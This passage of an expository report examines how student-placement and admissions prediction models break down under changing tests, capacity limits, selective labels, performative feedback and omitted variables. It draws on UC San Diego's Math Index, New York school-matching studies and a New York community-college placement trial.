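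The department denies that calculators mattered much. Math 2 grew twelvefold between 2020 and 2022, before the policy changed from discouraging calculators in 2023 to banning them in 2024. The department also says that the exam's questions are mostly conceptual, and that the number of students below calculus fell in 2024, even though the new thresholds did not affect that boundary. The timing strongly supports the department's view of the first surge. The fall in 2024 is weaker evidence about that year, because the ban may have hurt students near the bottom of the scale more than those near calculus, and the cohort may have been better prepared. Giving the exam to similar students with and without calculators would settle the matter more directly.

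Even the first surge may partly reflect a change in measurement. The department says that its placement practices stayed the same from 2020 to 2022, but fewer students arrived with SAT or ACT scores once UC stopped asking for them. The workgroup thinks a much smaller share of students probably had to take the placement exam when scores were required. If some students would have qualified for precalculus with an SAT score but not with the exam, Math 2 enrollment would have risen without any decline in what students knew.

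Several other results suggest that students really did change. A survey of mathematics departments at the other UC campuses, which do not all use the same test, found that the number of first-year students unable to start precalculus had doubled or tripled in five years. Daily Bruin's *Grades in introductory math classes are declining across the UC, data shows* (2026) reports that grades in introductory mathematics at UCLA, the Los Angeles campus, have fallen significantly in five years. These declines don't depend on San Diego's thresholds. But *UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) notes that UC's graduation rates have edged up since 2020 and that more students return for a second year. Students could therefore appear to be improving if a model predicted graduation, but declining if it predicted calculus results.

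In autumn 2023 the department also gave 138 Math 2 students a 30-question test on material from grades 1 to 8. Only about a quarter had gaps confined to high-school topics. This showed that the course no longer suited most of its students, and it led to the redesign. The test can't measure the decline, since no earlier cohort had taken it.

Failure rates are the department's best evidence for its new thresholds. In Math 3B's first year, 42% of students failed in autumn 2024, 51% in winter and 37% in spring. The department concluded that many lacked the necessary background, and changed the criteria to send more students to Math 2. In autumn 2025 the failure rate was 15%.

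A fall that large suggests the earlier placements were too high for many students. But a stricter threshold will usually lower the failure rate, whether or not it is better. In the original record of 1,000 students, 27% of the 700 in the advanced course fail. If the college admitted only high scorers, 10% of them would fail, but it would hold back 240 middle scorers who would have passed. To weigh placing students too high against holding them back unnecessarily, the department would need to know how many of the students it moved down to Math 2 would have passed Math 3B that autumn, and those students have no Math 3B result.

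Placement in Math 2 is at least associated with later difficulty. Between 2017 and 2023, 24.1% of students who started in Math 2 got a D or an F in the first course of the less demanding calculus sequence, or withdrew from it. The figure was 15.2% for those who started in Math 3C and around 10% for those who went straight into calculus.

### The Math Index

Applicants can't take the placement exam before admission, so the workgroup proposed predicting its result from their transcripts. Its Math Index is the estimated chance that an applicant, once enrolled, would have to take Math 2 or 3B. A high index is therefore a bad sign. The workgroup planned to use either a straight-line equation or a logit model, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1:

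P(Math 2 or 3B | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …))).

The features *x* include the grades in the three required courses, usually Algebra I, Geometry and Algebra II. They also include the number, level, subject and average grade of any further mathematics courses, the last year the student took mathematics, the overall grade average and the high school. The weights *β* are the ones that best fit the data on past students.

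The workgroup considered a student's high school essential to the prediction. It tested whether all Californian schools that sent students into San Diego's mathematics-heavy majors graded to the same standard, and put the probability at less than 0.01%. Giving each school its own weight lets the model make different predictions from the same grade, depending on which school awarded it. The weights correct for differences between schools in the training years. If a school later starts marking more generously, the predictions for its students will be too high until the university refits the model.

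Applicants' overall ratings would remain the main guide to admission. The index would apply only to those whose first-choice major needs calculus and who haven't already proved their mathematics through college credit or suitable exams. One option was a strict cut-off. The other was a running total of expected remedial students,

Σ P(enrols)ᵢ × (Math Index)ᵢ,

which admissions staff would keep below a target. An applicant with a 25% chance of enrolling and an index of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the total. For 2026–27, the workgroup recommended no more than 300 students in the two courses.

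The estimate has to use enrolment chances that vary between applicants. Suppose the university admits 1,000 applicants with an index of 0.05, of whom 15% enrol, and 1,000 with an index of 0.5, of whom 35% enrol. About 183 remedial students will enrol. If staff used the average enrolment rate of 25% for everyone, they would expect about 138. The workgroup notes that the strongest applicants are less likely to enrol, because they have offers from other leading universities, and suggests a separate model to predict enrolment.

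A more serious problem is that the label meant different things in 2023 and 2024, and the first version was to be trained on students who entered in those two years. Math 2 was the only remedial course in 2023. In 2024 there were two, and the threshold for leaving them was higher, so a student with the same transcript and knowledge could count as "not remedial" in 2023 and "remedial" in 2024.

A model that pools the two years without allowing for this will estimate something in between. Among all first-year students, 7.0% were in the remedial group in 2023 and 12.5% in 2024, or 9.8% over both years. If later cohorts resembled the 2024 cohort and the error were proportional for every applicant, a running total of 300 would correspond to about 380 actual students. This is a rough guide, since the index covers only certain majors. A separate constant for each year would remove much of the error.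 The department could also apply the 2024 thresholds to the 2023 exam scores, though the change in calculator policy makes those scores less comparable.

The workgroup recognised that it couldn't yet predict Math 2 and Math 3B separately, because 2023 had no such division. It also planned to hold back the 2025 cohort to test the model, which is a better check than a random split of the 2023 and 2024 records. A gap between predicted and actual placements in 2025 would be a warning, but it would not show whether the label, the students or that year's admissions rules had caused it.

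The university was to review the index every year and adjust its weights as new placements arrived. The workgroup expected the growing record to make the predictions more accurate. More years of data would help with schools that send only a few students, but only if old grades and placements still mean the same as new ones. Even with annual refitting, the university would have applied a model built on 2023 and 2024 entrants to people entering in 2026, whose grades reflect two more years of changes in marking and in the use of AI.

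The university would also lack placement results for applicants whom the index kept out, which is known as the selective-labels problem. The workgroup suggested admitting a small random sample without using the index, then comparing the students' predicted placements with their actual ones. San Diego's rules allow this for up to 2% of admitted students. If a quarter of those admitted enrol, a class of 7,800 requires about 31,000 offers, so the sample could include about 620 offers and 155 enrolled students. With a remedial rate of 12%, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points. A sample of that size could reveal a large overall error but would provide almost no information about individual schools.

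### Autumn 2026 and the dispute over tests

The workgroup planned to use the index for the first time in winter and spring 2026, when the university chose its autumn entrants. There is no clear public evidence that the index was used, and no published result. UC San Diego Academic Senate's *Quick Notes for Representative Assembly Members to Share at Department Meetings* (March 2026) report that the workgroup's findings had prompted a review of admissions across UC, but they do not mention the index. The university did adopt another of the workgroup's recommendations, telling new students who needed mathematics for their majors to take the placement exam by June 1, early enough for many of them to study over the summer.

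The only enrolment figures for autumn 2026 come from a weak source. The College Investor's *UC San Diego's Remedial Math Class Is Full* (2026) relies on a screenshot of the booking system that someone posted on Reddit in September. It showed two full Math 2 sections with a combined 190 seats and 175 names on the waiting lists. If these were 365 different first-year students, Math 2 alone would exceed the target of 300 for both courses. But some students may have joined both lists, and a booking system doesn't record how many students the department placed in the course. The figures don't show whether the index worked or whether anyone used it.

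The argument over admissions tests has moved to the whole UC system. In May 2026, faculty members published an open letter calling for the tests' return, which about 15% of the faculty have signed, according to Just Equations. Anastas (2026), in *University of California faculty to review SAT/ACT policy, preparatory course requirements*, reported the start of a formal faculty review in June. In August, a letter on a California State Senate (2026) website asked the Regents to reinstate the SAT or ACT as soon as possible. Just Equations reports that a faculty admissions committee will send its recommendation to the full faculty senate in February 2027, and the senate will advise the Regents in June 2027.

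Applicants for autumn 2027 still don't have to submit scores. *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu* says that UC has not decided about 2028 or later years, and that any change would follow a vote by the Regents and give families time to prepare.

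## How limited places and past decisions distort the record

The meaning of a score can change, and so can the meaning of the outcome recorded with it. Whether a student got a place, or has a result at all, depends partly on who else applied and what the college decided.

### When places are limited

Suppose the label is whether an applicant gets a place, instead of whether a student passes. An invented college has 500 places in its advanced course. It fills them by score and draws lots among students with equal scores:

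| Cohort of 1,000 | High scorers | Middle scorers | Places left for middle scorers | A middle scorer's chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 300 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Stronger | 400 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Weaker | 200 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

The admission rule never changes, but a middle scorer's chance of admission, P(Y|X), ranges from 25% to 75% because the mix of other students changes. Importance weighting can't correct this concept shift, because it leaves middle scorers' past admission rate at 50%.

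Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, analyse this dependence with choice functions, which economists use to describe selection from a set. A choice function *C* takes the whole set of applicants *X* and returns the set of those admitted, *C*(*X*). With *q* places, it admits everyone if there are at most *q* applicants, and exactly *q* of them otherwise. Two properties determine how hard its decisions are to predict:

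- Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one more person applies.
- Variability is the largest number of different admitted students who could lose their place, depending on who the extra applicant is. The basic definition covers rules with an instability of 1.

A school that takes the *q* students with the best grades has an instability of 1, since a strong newcomer pushes out one student. Its variability is also 1, because that student is always the admitted student with the lowest grades. If the school instead gives half its places to the best English scores and half to the best maths scores, a newcomer still pushes out only one student, but which student depends on whether the newcomer is good at English or maths, so the variability is 2.

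Most prediction models score applicants one at a time and predict admission for everyone at or above a fixed cut-off. Dong and colleagues prove that such a model can represent only rules with an instability of 0, and no rule with limited places has an instability of 0. If there are *q* places and *q* people apply, all of them get in. If a different *q* people apply with them, half of the combined group must be rejected. A model that ranks the scores and predicts admission for the top *q* can represent any rule based on a single ranking, which means any rule with an instability and variability of 1. It can't represent a rule for which either number is higher, because a single ranking always puts the same student last.

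Some rules are far more unstable. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a music director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and otherwise takes the most talented players. Cellists are scarce, so the director admits all of them, turns some violinists away and gives the remaining places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, that cellist and a previously rejected violinist get in, and two bassists lose their places. The decisions change for three existing applicants, so the instability is 3. It would be 5 if the director wanted string trios and 7 for quartets. In general, instability can be as high as twice the number of places.

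### The test on New York high schools

Eighth-graders in New York City rank the high-school programmes they want, and a central algorithm matches each student to one. Dong and colleagues used data on 58,500 students from 2021 and 57,331 from 2022, and studied 199 programmes that had turned away at least one applicant in each year. The algorithm never considers a student for programmes they ranked below the one that takes them, so the researchers counted only the applications it had considered, which numbered 107,128 in 2021 and 104,501 in 2022.

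Each programme fills its seats from one or more queues, each with its own ranking. "Screened" programmes rank students by grade group, with a lottery number to break ties, and "open" programmes rank them without using grades. Programmes of both types have one queue each. "Educational option" programmes have three, for students with low, medium and high grades. A diversity scheme that reserves seats for some students doubles the number of queues. The variability of each rule equals its number of queues, which is 1, 2, 3 or 6. All these rules have an instability of 1.

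Real outcomes would have mixed the effect of new applicants with the effect of new rules. Chalkbeat's *New NYC high school admissions rules could slow pandemic-era diversity gains* (2022) reports that about 60% of eighth-graders had qualified for priority at screened schools the previous year, and that officials expected about 20% to qualify under stricter rules. Dong and colleagues therefore used a simulator that applied the 2022 rules to both years. It reproduced 98.79% of the actual decisions in 2022 and 91.47% in 2021.

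They trained a separate logistic regression for each programme and rule on the 2021 applicants, giving it only the features that the rule used. They then tested it on mixtures of the two years' applicants, from all 2021 to all 2022 in steps of 10%. The share of applicants admitted stayed constant. For comparison, they added three invented rules. Two admitted everyone with a good enough lottery number and have an instability of 0, and the third has an instability of 5.

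As the share of 2022 applicants rose, accuracy stayed roughly constant for the rules with an instability of 0 and fell for the others, with larger drops for more unstable rules. Among the real rules, accuracy barely fell with one queue and fell further with more, though six queues were little worse than three. Predictions also got worse for the 2021 applicants in the mixtures, whose features and outcomes the model had trained on. Their features hadn't changed, but some of their simulated outcomes had because they faced different rivals. In a test with artificial data, accuracy fell substantially for the more unstable and variable rules even when both cohorts came from the same distribution. Chance differences between cohorts can therefore be enough to lower accuracy.

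In 2022, more than half of the students had the highest possible grade and more than half fell into the top group, so the lottery number decided far more cases. Logistic regression still worked when it ranked applicants and took the top *q*, because it gives applicants with slightly better lottery numbers slightly better scores. With a fixed cut-off, its predictions for screened programmes were very poor. The predictions of a decision-tree method, which can give many students with similar lottery numbers the same score, were also very poor.

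The experiment made prediction as easy as possible, with known rules, complete features and no change in policy. Prediction is probably harder at a college where people read essays, although the experiment's evidence on highly unstable rules comes from one artificial example.

New York City avoids the problem for most programmes by not training a model on past decisions. NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* describes how economists re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times, changing application patterns slightly each time, and counted how often each type of student got an offer. Families see a high chance (99%), a medium one (about half) or a low one (1%). The method needs rules that a computer can apply, so the city shows no chances for programmes that use auditions or their own assessments. It also assumes that this year's applicants will resemble last year's, apart from small variations.

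### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Limited places also determine which students get a result. Suppose that, in the running example, teachers had let only 60 of the 300 low scorers into the advanced course, choosing those they expected to cope, and that 42 of them passed. The recorded pass rate for low scorers is then 70%, although only 30% of all 300 would have passed. With a 50% cut-off, a system trained on this record would put every low scorer in the next cohort into the advanced course. If there were 300 of them again, 210 would fail. A test on held-back records would not reveal the error, because teachers had chosen those low scorers too.

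When a court keeps a defendant in jail, it can't observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* traces to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives loans and hiring as further examples.

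Let *u* be the pass rate that the 240 excluded low scorers would have had. The pass rate for all low scorers is then

P(pass | low) = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × *u*.

The record contains no information about *u*, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. (In the example, *u* is 20%, which gives a true rate of 30%.) Every correction has to narrow this range with an assumption or new data.

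A common assumption is that, among students with the same recorded features, those let in were no different from those kept out. Statisticians then call the missing outcomes "missing at random". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get a single estimate of a system's fairness and accuracy under this assumption, provided the two groups also overlap. Here the assumption sets *u* at 70% and corrects nothing, because the teachers used knowledge that isn't in the record. For cases like this, the paper derives only a range of possible values.

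Recording what the teachers knew may not be enough. Suppose they let in exactly those low scorers who had done their homework. Adding homework to the features makes the first assumption true, but overlap fails, because no low scorer without homework has a result. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail in such settings even when the record contains every relevant fact. They propose using experts' consistent judgements to fill in the missing results. For example, the college could record a fail for any student whom all the teachers would have kept out. This assumes that experts who agree are right. If the teachers had agreed on all 240 students, the estimate would be 14%, because the method would count the 48 who would have passed as fails.

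*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers instead. One teacher might let in a student whom another would keep out. Suppose that strict teachers let in 20% of their low scorers, of whom 70% pass, and lenient teachers let in 60%, of whom 45% pass. Out of every 100 low scorers with a lenient teacher, 27 are known to pass and 40 have no result, so between 27% and 67% would pass if all were let in. If the college also assumes that those kept out would have done no better than those let in, the upper limit falls to 45%. That is below the cut-off, so the college would know to place low scorers in the preparatory course. This reasoning requires both kinds of teacher to have similar students, as they would if students were assigned at random, and requires teachers to affect results only through the decision to let a student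 in.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists student placement among the fields with this problem. It estimates the missing outcomes by expectation-maximisation, the method used earlier to estimate a new pass rate. The estimates add no real results, so they too depend on assumptions about how people made the original decisions.

The most direct remedy is to admit some students at random, as San Diego's workgroup proposed for admissions. If the college had admitted 50 of the 240 excluded low scorers by lottery, about 10 would have passed. The estimate of *u* would then be about 20%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and the estimate for all low scorers about 30%. This method requires no assumption about the teachers, but about 40 of the students admitted by lottery would have failed the course.

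The effect of fitting a model only to students who would have been admitted under the old test varies by subject. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) compares such a model with one fitted to a much wider group at one of the New York State colleges in the experiment. In English, the restricted model's mean squared error was 0.39, against 0.23 for the other. In maths, the figures were 0.23 and 0.22. Giving every student a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25, which is lower than the restricted English model's.

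### Placements that change later data

Many of the excluded low scorers will take the advanced course after the preparatory one, so they will eventually have a result. But if half of them pass, that doesn't mean half would have passed if they had gone straight in, because the preparatory course may have taught them something. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this problem from selective labels. In this problem, the placement decision affects the outcome itself, and each student's outcome can be observed under only one of the possible decisions.

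Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a model, such as the weights in an equation, and let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

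PR(*θ*) = E_{(X,Y)∼*D*(*θ*)}[*L*(*θ*; X, Y)].

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that results from using it. A college that retrains a stable model on that data gets the same model back.

A stable model is not always optimal. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, half the students would pass at a rate of 70% and half at 30%, but predictions also affect their confidence. For each point by which a prediction is above or below 50%, the pass rate moves a tenth of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts about 72% and 28%, and these match the resulting pass rates. The optimal model, judged by squared error, predicts 75% and 25%, though the resulting rates are 72.5% and 27.5%. Its error is still slightly lower because its more extreme predictions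 push pass rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), explains that a model can predict well either by learning existing patterns or by steering outcomes. The difference matters to a college that cares about its students, because a prediction of failure counts as accurate even if it caused the failure.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A fixed cut-off can break the last condition. Suppose a college tutors every student whose predicted chance of passing is below 50%, and one group passes at 40% without tutoring and 70% with it. The first model predicts 40%,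 so the group gets tutoring and 70% pass. The college retrains the model, which now predicts 70%, and the tutoring stops. The pass rate falls back to 40%, and the cycle starts again. The college could estimate the two pass rates separately if it recorded who had tutoring and had results from similar students with and without it.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from the results. In the paper's worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data its owner has. The paper's real data concern job training rather than schools.

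### Evidence from schools

Dropout warnings are the standard educational example of performative prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that school districts predict graduation in order to change it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that this makes such models harder to train and evaluate. In Wisconsin, for example, some high-risk students may have graduated on time because their schools helped them, so some of the system's apparent errors may have been successes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Faria and colleagues in which early-warning systems helped reduce chronic absence and course failure. Warnings can therefore change the outcomes that later models learn from.

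The evidence is less clear on how much a course placement changes what a student learns. Bergman and colleagues review the research on grouping students by attainment. In an experiment in Kenya, schools that grouped students this way had better test scores in both the higher and the lower groups. The evidence on American remedial courses is mixed, and several studies of students near the cut-off found no effect, so feedback through teaching may be small for those students. None of these studies followed a placement system through repeated retraining, so there is little evidence on whether the cycles in the tutoring example happen in real colleges.

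Evidence from Chile also suggests that predictions change where students apply. According to the review *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), personalised information about admission chances reduced mistakes in college applications there and improved the resulting matches. But if many applicants respond to the same prediction, they can make it false. NYC Public Schools acknowledges that it did not know how its tool would affect families' choices.

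In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated such a response with New York's data from 2024–25. They recommended nearby, high-performing programmes to every eligible student from certain middle schools who had a high chance of an offer. As more students followed the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply, even among students whose original chance was at least 99%. Students with the fewest good programmes nearby lost most. They then capped the number of students recommended each programme, using simulations to keep acceptance rates at 80% or more.

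They tested the limited version in a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Of the 444 applicants who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. Among 822 applicants in the control group, 10.5% applied to a programme that the system would have recommended to them. In the group that received recommendations, 5.6% got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). No applicant was rejected by a programme that the system had recommended to them. The trial supports the claim that recommendations change applications, but the evidence that unlimited recommendations would be self-defeating in New York still comes from simulations with assumed take-up rates.

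## What happens when a relevant variable is left out

In the earlier example, teachers let 60 of the 300 low scorers into the advanced course. Of those 60, 70% passed. Only 20% of the other 240 would have passed, so the pass rate for the whole group would have been 30%. Suppose the teachers chose the 60 because they knew these students had been ill on the day of the test.

Illness is an omitted variable because it helps predict the outcome but isn't among the system's features. From the scores alone, the system predicts a 30% chance of passing for all 300 students, and a 50% cut-off keeps them all out. If the college recorded illness, it would let in the 60 who were ill, of whom 18 would fail. It would then misplace 66 low scorers instead of 90.

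A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because 30% of the low scorers really would pass. A larger record wouldn't reveal it either. Leaving out a variable doesn't always misplace students, though. If the ill students passed at 45% and the others at about 26%, recording illness would sharpen the predictions but leave all 300 students below the cut-off.

### A hidden change in the mix

An omitted variable can also make a prediction go wrong later. Suppose that half of the 400 middle scorers took a preparatory summer course before they arrived. Those who took it pass at 80% and the others at 40%, so the group passes at 60%. In the next cohort, only a quarter of the middle scorers took the summer course:

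| Middle scorers | Took the summer course (80% pass) | Did not (40% pass) | Pass rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cohort | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| Next cohort | 100 | 300 | 50% |

If Z stands for the omitted variable, the pass rate at a given score is an average over its values:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, *z*) P(*z*|X).

In the example, the pass rates P(Y|X, *z*) stay at 80% and 40%, but the shares P(*z*|X) change, so P(Y|X) changes too. This is a concept shift for a college that has only the scores, but a covariate shift for a college that also records who took the summer course, whose predictions of 80% and 40% are still right. That college would misplace 140 of the new middle scorers, compared with 200 if it had only the scores.

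When the omitted variable has two values, the change in the overall pass rate is the gap between the two groups' pass rates multiplied by the change in the share of the group with the higher rate, here 40 points × −0.25 = −10 points. A variable can therefore matter a great deal to individuals without making the system's predictions less accurate, provided the shares stay the same. If a fifth of low scorers are ill on the test day every year, the predicted pass rate of 30% stays correct for low scorers as a group, but the college goes on excluding students who would have passed.

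### Noise in a single test

Illness is one of many reasons why a score can differ from what a student knows. Let *T* be the student's readiness and *E* an error that averages zero, so that the score is *X* = *T* + *E*. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from readiness:

*ρ* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

Suppose readiness has a standard deviation of 10 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 8. The reliability is then 100/164, or 0.61. If two students differ in readiness by 10 points and the errors follow a normal curve, the weaker student gets the higher score 19% of the time. Averaging two such tests halves the variance of the error, which raises the reliability to 0.76 and lowers the chance of ranking the two students in the wrong order to 11%.

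This calculation requires the two errors to be independent. A second test on the same afternoon would repeat most of the error due to illness. School grades are a better second measure in this respect because students earn them over several years and from several teachers. Grades have their own errors, such as differences in marking between schools.

Noise also makes a score's meaning depend on the rest of the cohort. If readiness and errors both follow normal curves and the cohort's average readiness is *μ*, the expected readiness of a student who scores *x* is

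E[*T* | *X* = *x*] = *ρx* + (1 − *ρ*)*μ*.

If *μ* falls from 50 to 45, the expected readiness of a student who scores 50 falls from 50 to about 48, even though the test and its marking have not changed. If the 50 is the average of two tests, expected readiness falls only to 48.8. So a second measure reduces both the misranking and the concept shift.

The 8-point error in this example is the figure that *Improving the Targeting of Treatment* (Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield, 2012) cites for the algebra part of COMPASS, a computerized placement test that ACT has since withdrawn. A student could receive an algebra score after answering as few as eight questions. One college system used a cut-off of 30, which could not be distinguished with 95% confidence from the lowest possible score, 15.

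### School grades instead of placement tests

Scott-Clayton and colleagues estimated how many students such tests misplace. They used records from an urban system of six community colleges, with nearly 70,000 entrants, and a state system of 50 colleges, with 49,000. They modelled the chance of earning at least a B and the chance of failing, using data from students who went straight into a college-level course. They applied the model to everyone who had taken a placement test and had a school record. They counted a placement as a severe error if a student took a remedial course but would have earned a B or better in the college-level one, or entered the college-level course and would have failed it.

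By this measure, the tests severely misplaced about one in four students in maths and one in three in English. Most of the errors placed students too low. In the urban system, 18.5% of those who took the maths test and 28.9% of those who took the English tests were in remedial courses despite being likely to earn at least a B.

Scott-Clayton and colleagues then simulated placement by school grades and courses alone, keeping the share of students sent to remedial courses the same. Out of every 100 students, 4 to 8 fewer would be severely misplaced, though the reduction was smaller for maths in the urban system. In one of the state system's samples, the share of directly placed students who earned at least a C rose from 76% to 89% in the simulation.

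Adding the test scores back brought a small further gain in the urban system and none in the state system, where some results were slightly worse. Extremely noisy scores can have that effect. With any of the measures, a fifth to a third of students were still severely misplaced, so school records don't supply everything the tests leave out.

These figures rely on predictions for students who never took the college-level course directly, so the selective-labels problem also applies here. Leaving out the lowest scorers, a quarter to a half of all test-takers, did not change the pattern, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences among the remaining students. The choice of variable also affects which students are placed in college-level classes. If the urban system used school records alone for English, the black share of its college-level classes would fall from 31% to 15% and the Asian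 share would rise from 8% to 23%.

### The New York State trial

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork. Bergman and colleagues ran one at seven community colleges in New York State with 12,544 students, who began to enter in 2016. A computer assigned each student at random to one of two methods. One used only the college's usual placement test, in most cases ACCUPLACER. The other used a formula fitted to the college's earlier cohorts:

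predicted chance of a C or better = *β*₀ + *β*₁(school average) + *β*₂(test score) + …

The additional terms included the years since the student left school and the type of diploma. The researchers chose a linear formula because the colleges' placement software could not handle anything more complicated. They fitted it to all but the most recent year of records, then tested it on that year.

Among past students in college-level courses at the New York colleges, test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in maths, and school grades typically explained another 10% in each. Knowing which school a student had attended added little, whereas San Diego's workgroup considered it essential to the Math Index. One possible reason for the difference is that the New York colleges drew mostly on local schools, which may have differed less in their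 marking.

Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, followed the students for nine terms, or four and a half years. The last row of this table comes from their study and the others from the original one:

| Effect of using the formula | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students moved up to the college-level course | 15% | 49% |
| Students moved down to a remedial course | 8% | 6% |
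| Took the college-level course in the first term | +2.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Passed it in the first term | +1.9 points | +7 points |
| Passed it with a C or better within nine terms | +1.2 points (could be chance) | +2.1 points |

The formula picked out stronger students. Students whom only the formula would have let in passed at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than students whom only the test would have let in. But the colleges also admitted more students under the formula, especially in English, because faculty set cut-offs to keep pass rates at their old level. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the extra variables.

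The students whose placement changed provide a better test. By the ninth term, those moved up were about 8 points more likely to have passed college-level maths, and about 7 points more likely to have passed English, than similar students who had stayed in remedial courses. Those moved down were 5 points less likely to have passed maths and 7 points less likely to have passed English than similar students left in the college-level course. They should have gained too if the formula had correctly identified students who needed a remedial course. Kopko and colleagues conclude that students may have benefited more from wider access than from accurate placement. CAPR's *Evaluation of Alternative Placement Systems and Student Outcomes* likewise reports that students did better in college-level courses whether or not the formula predicted success.

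The result is less odd than it sounds, because the formula estimates only a student's chance of passing if the student goes straight into the college-level course. The best placement also depends on the student's chance of passing after taking the remedial course first. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of passing directly. If 60% of similar students in the remedial course go on to the college-level one, and 60% of those pass, the remedial route leads to a pass only 36% of the time. The student is then better off going straight in, even though the predicted chance of passing is below 50%. In the trial, only 62% of the students moved down in maths had started the college-level course by the ninth term, compared with 78% of similar students whom the colleges had left at college level. Bergman and colleagues note that a college could instead predict the effect of each placement, but that colleges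 don't seem to do this.

The formula also lacked school averages for about 38% of the students. For these, the software filled in a value and added a marker showing that the real one was missing. Kopko and colleagues point out that older students and immigrants may be unable to supply a transcript, so the marker partly reflects age and background, and its correct weight can change. If a college began collecting transcripts automatically from local schools, for example, the students still without one would differ from those without one in the earlier data.

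One college's results show that the test's errors were partly systematic. Nearly all its students would have entered the college-level course under at least one of the two methods, so the trial provided outcomes for almost the full range of students. On the maths test, Black students scored at least 0.37 standard deviations lower than white students who were equally likely to pass the course. On the formula's scale, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.07.

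### Variables that stand in for others

When a test measures readiness imperfectly, other facts about a student can carry information that the score misses. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows this for a linear model whose features share a common cause. The model gives no weight, on average, to features that don't cause the outcome if those that do are measured exactly, but it gives them some weight if the measurements are noisy. A placement model could therefore use family income even if income made no difference to passing once readiness was known.

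A record that leaves out income can still contain information about it through other variables, called proxies. In *AI and Holistic Review* (2019), a study of American college applications, basic machine-learning models predicted applicants' gender and household income. Their best F1 scores, which combine the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found, were 79% for gender and 74% for income.

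Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, measured what a ranking loses when it has no direct information on background. A selective American university had used SAT or ACT scores to sort applications into pools before staff read them. The researchers trained a decision-tree model on most of its 13,248 applications from 2019–20, without those scores, and tested it on the other 2,650. They then compared top pools of 1,509 applicants:

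| How the top pool was chosen | Share of admitted applicants it contained | Share of the pool from under-represented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| The university's method, based on test scores | 82.5% | 8.7% |
| Model without SAT or ACT scores | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| The same model with those scores added | 92.6% | 20.3% |
| The model without scores or background facts | 87.1% | 14.6% |

The background facts included race, sex, family income and parents' education. Removing them made the model clearly worse at predicting admission, while adding the test scores made no significant difference. But the model was predicting the university's own decisions, so the results don't show which applicants would have done well there. The model was also evaluated on applications from the same year as its training data, and the researchers warn that applicants may differ once tests are optional.

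*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) used data on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers, with their actual college grades as the label. A model that included race ranked applicants better than one that didn't. Colleges using its ranking could admit a larger share of minority students while keeping the average college grade of admitted students the same. The model without race misranked some Black students because it applied one set of weights to everyone, although school results such as test scores had a different relationship to college success for Black and white students.

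In later work, the admissions researchers concluded that removing race from such rankings harms diversity without improving academic merit (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*). Removing race became a practical question for selective colleges in the 2023–24 admissions cycle. A change in admissions policy also alters what past decisions can predict, because a model trained on decisions that took race into account has learned to predict decisions made under a policy that colleges no longer use. Whether a college may or should use such variables is a separate question from whether they improve predictions.

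### When an extra variable does harm

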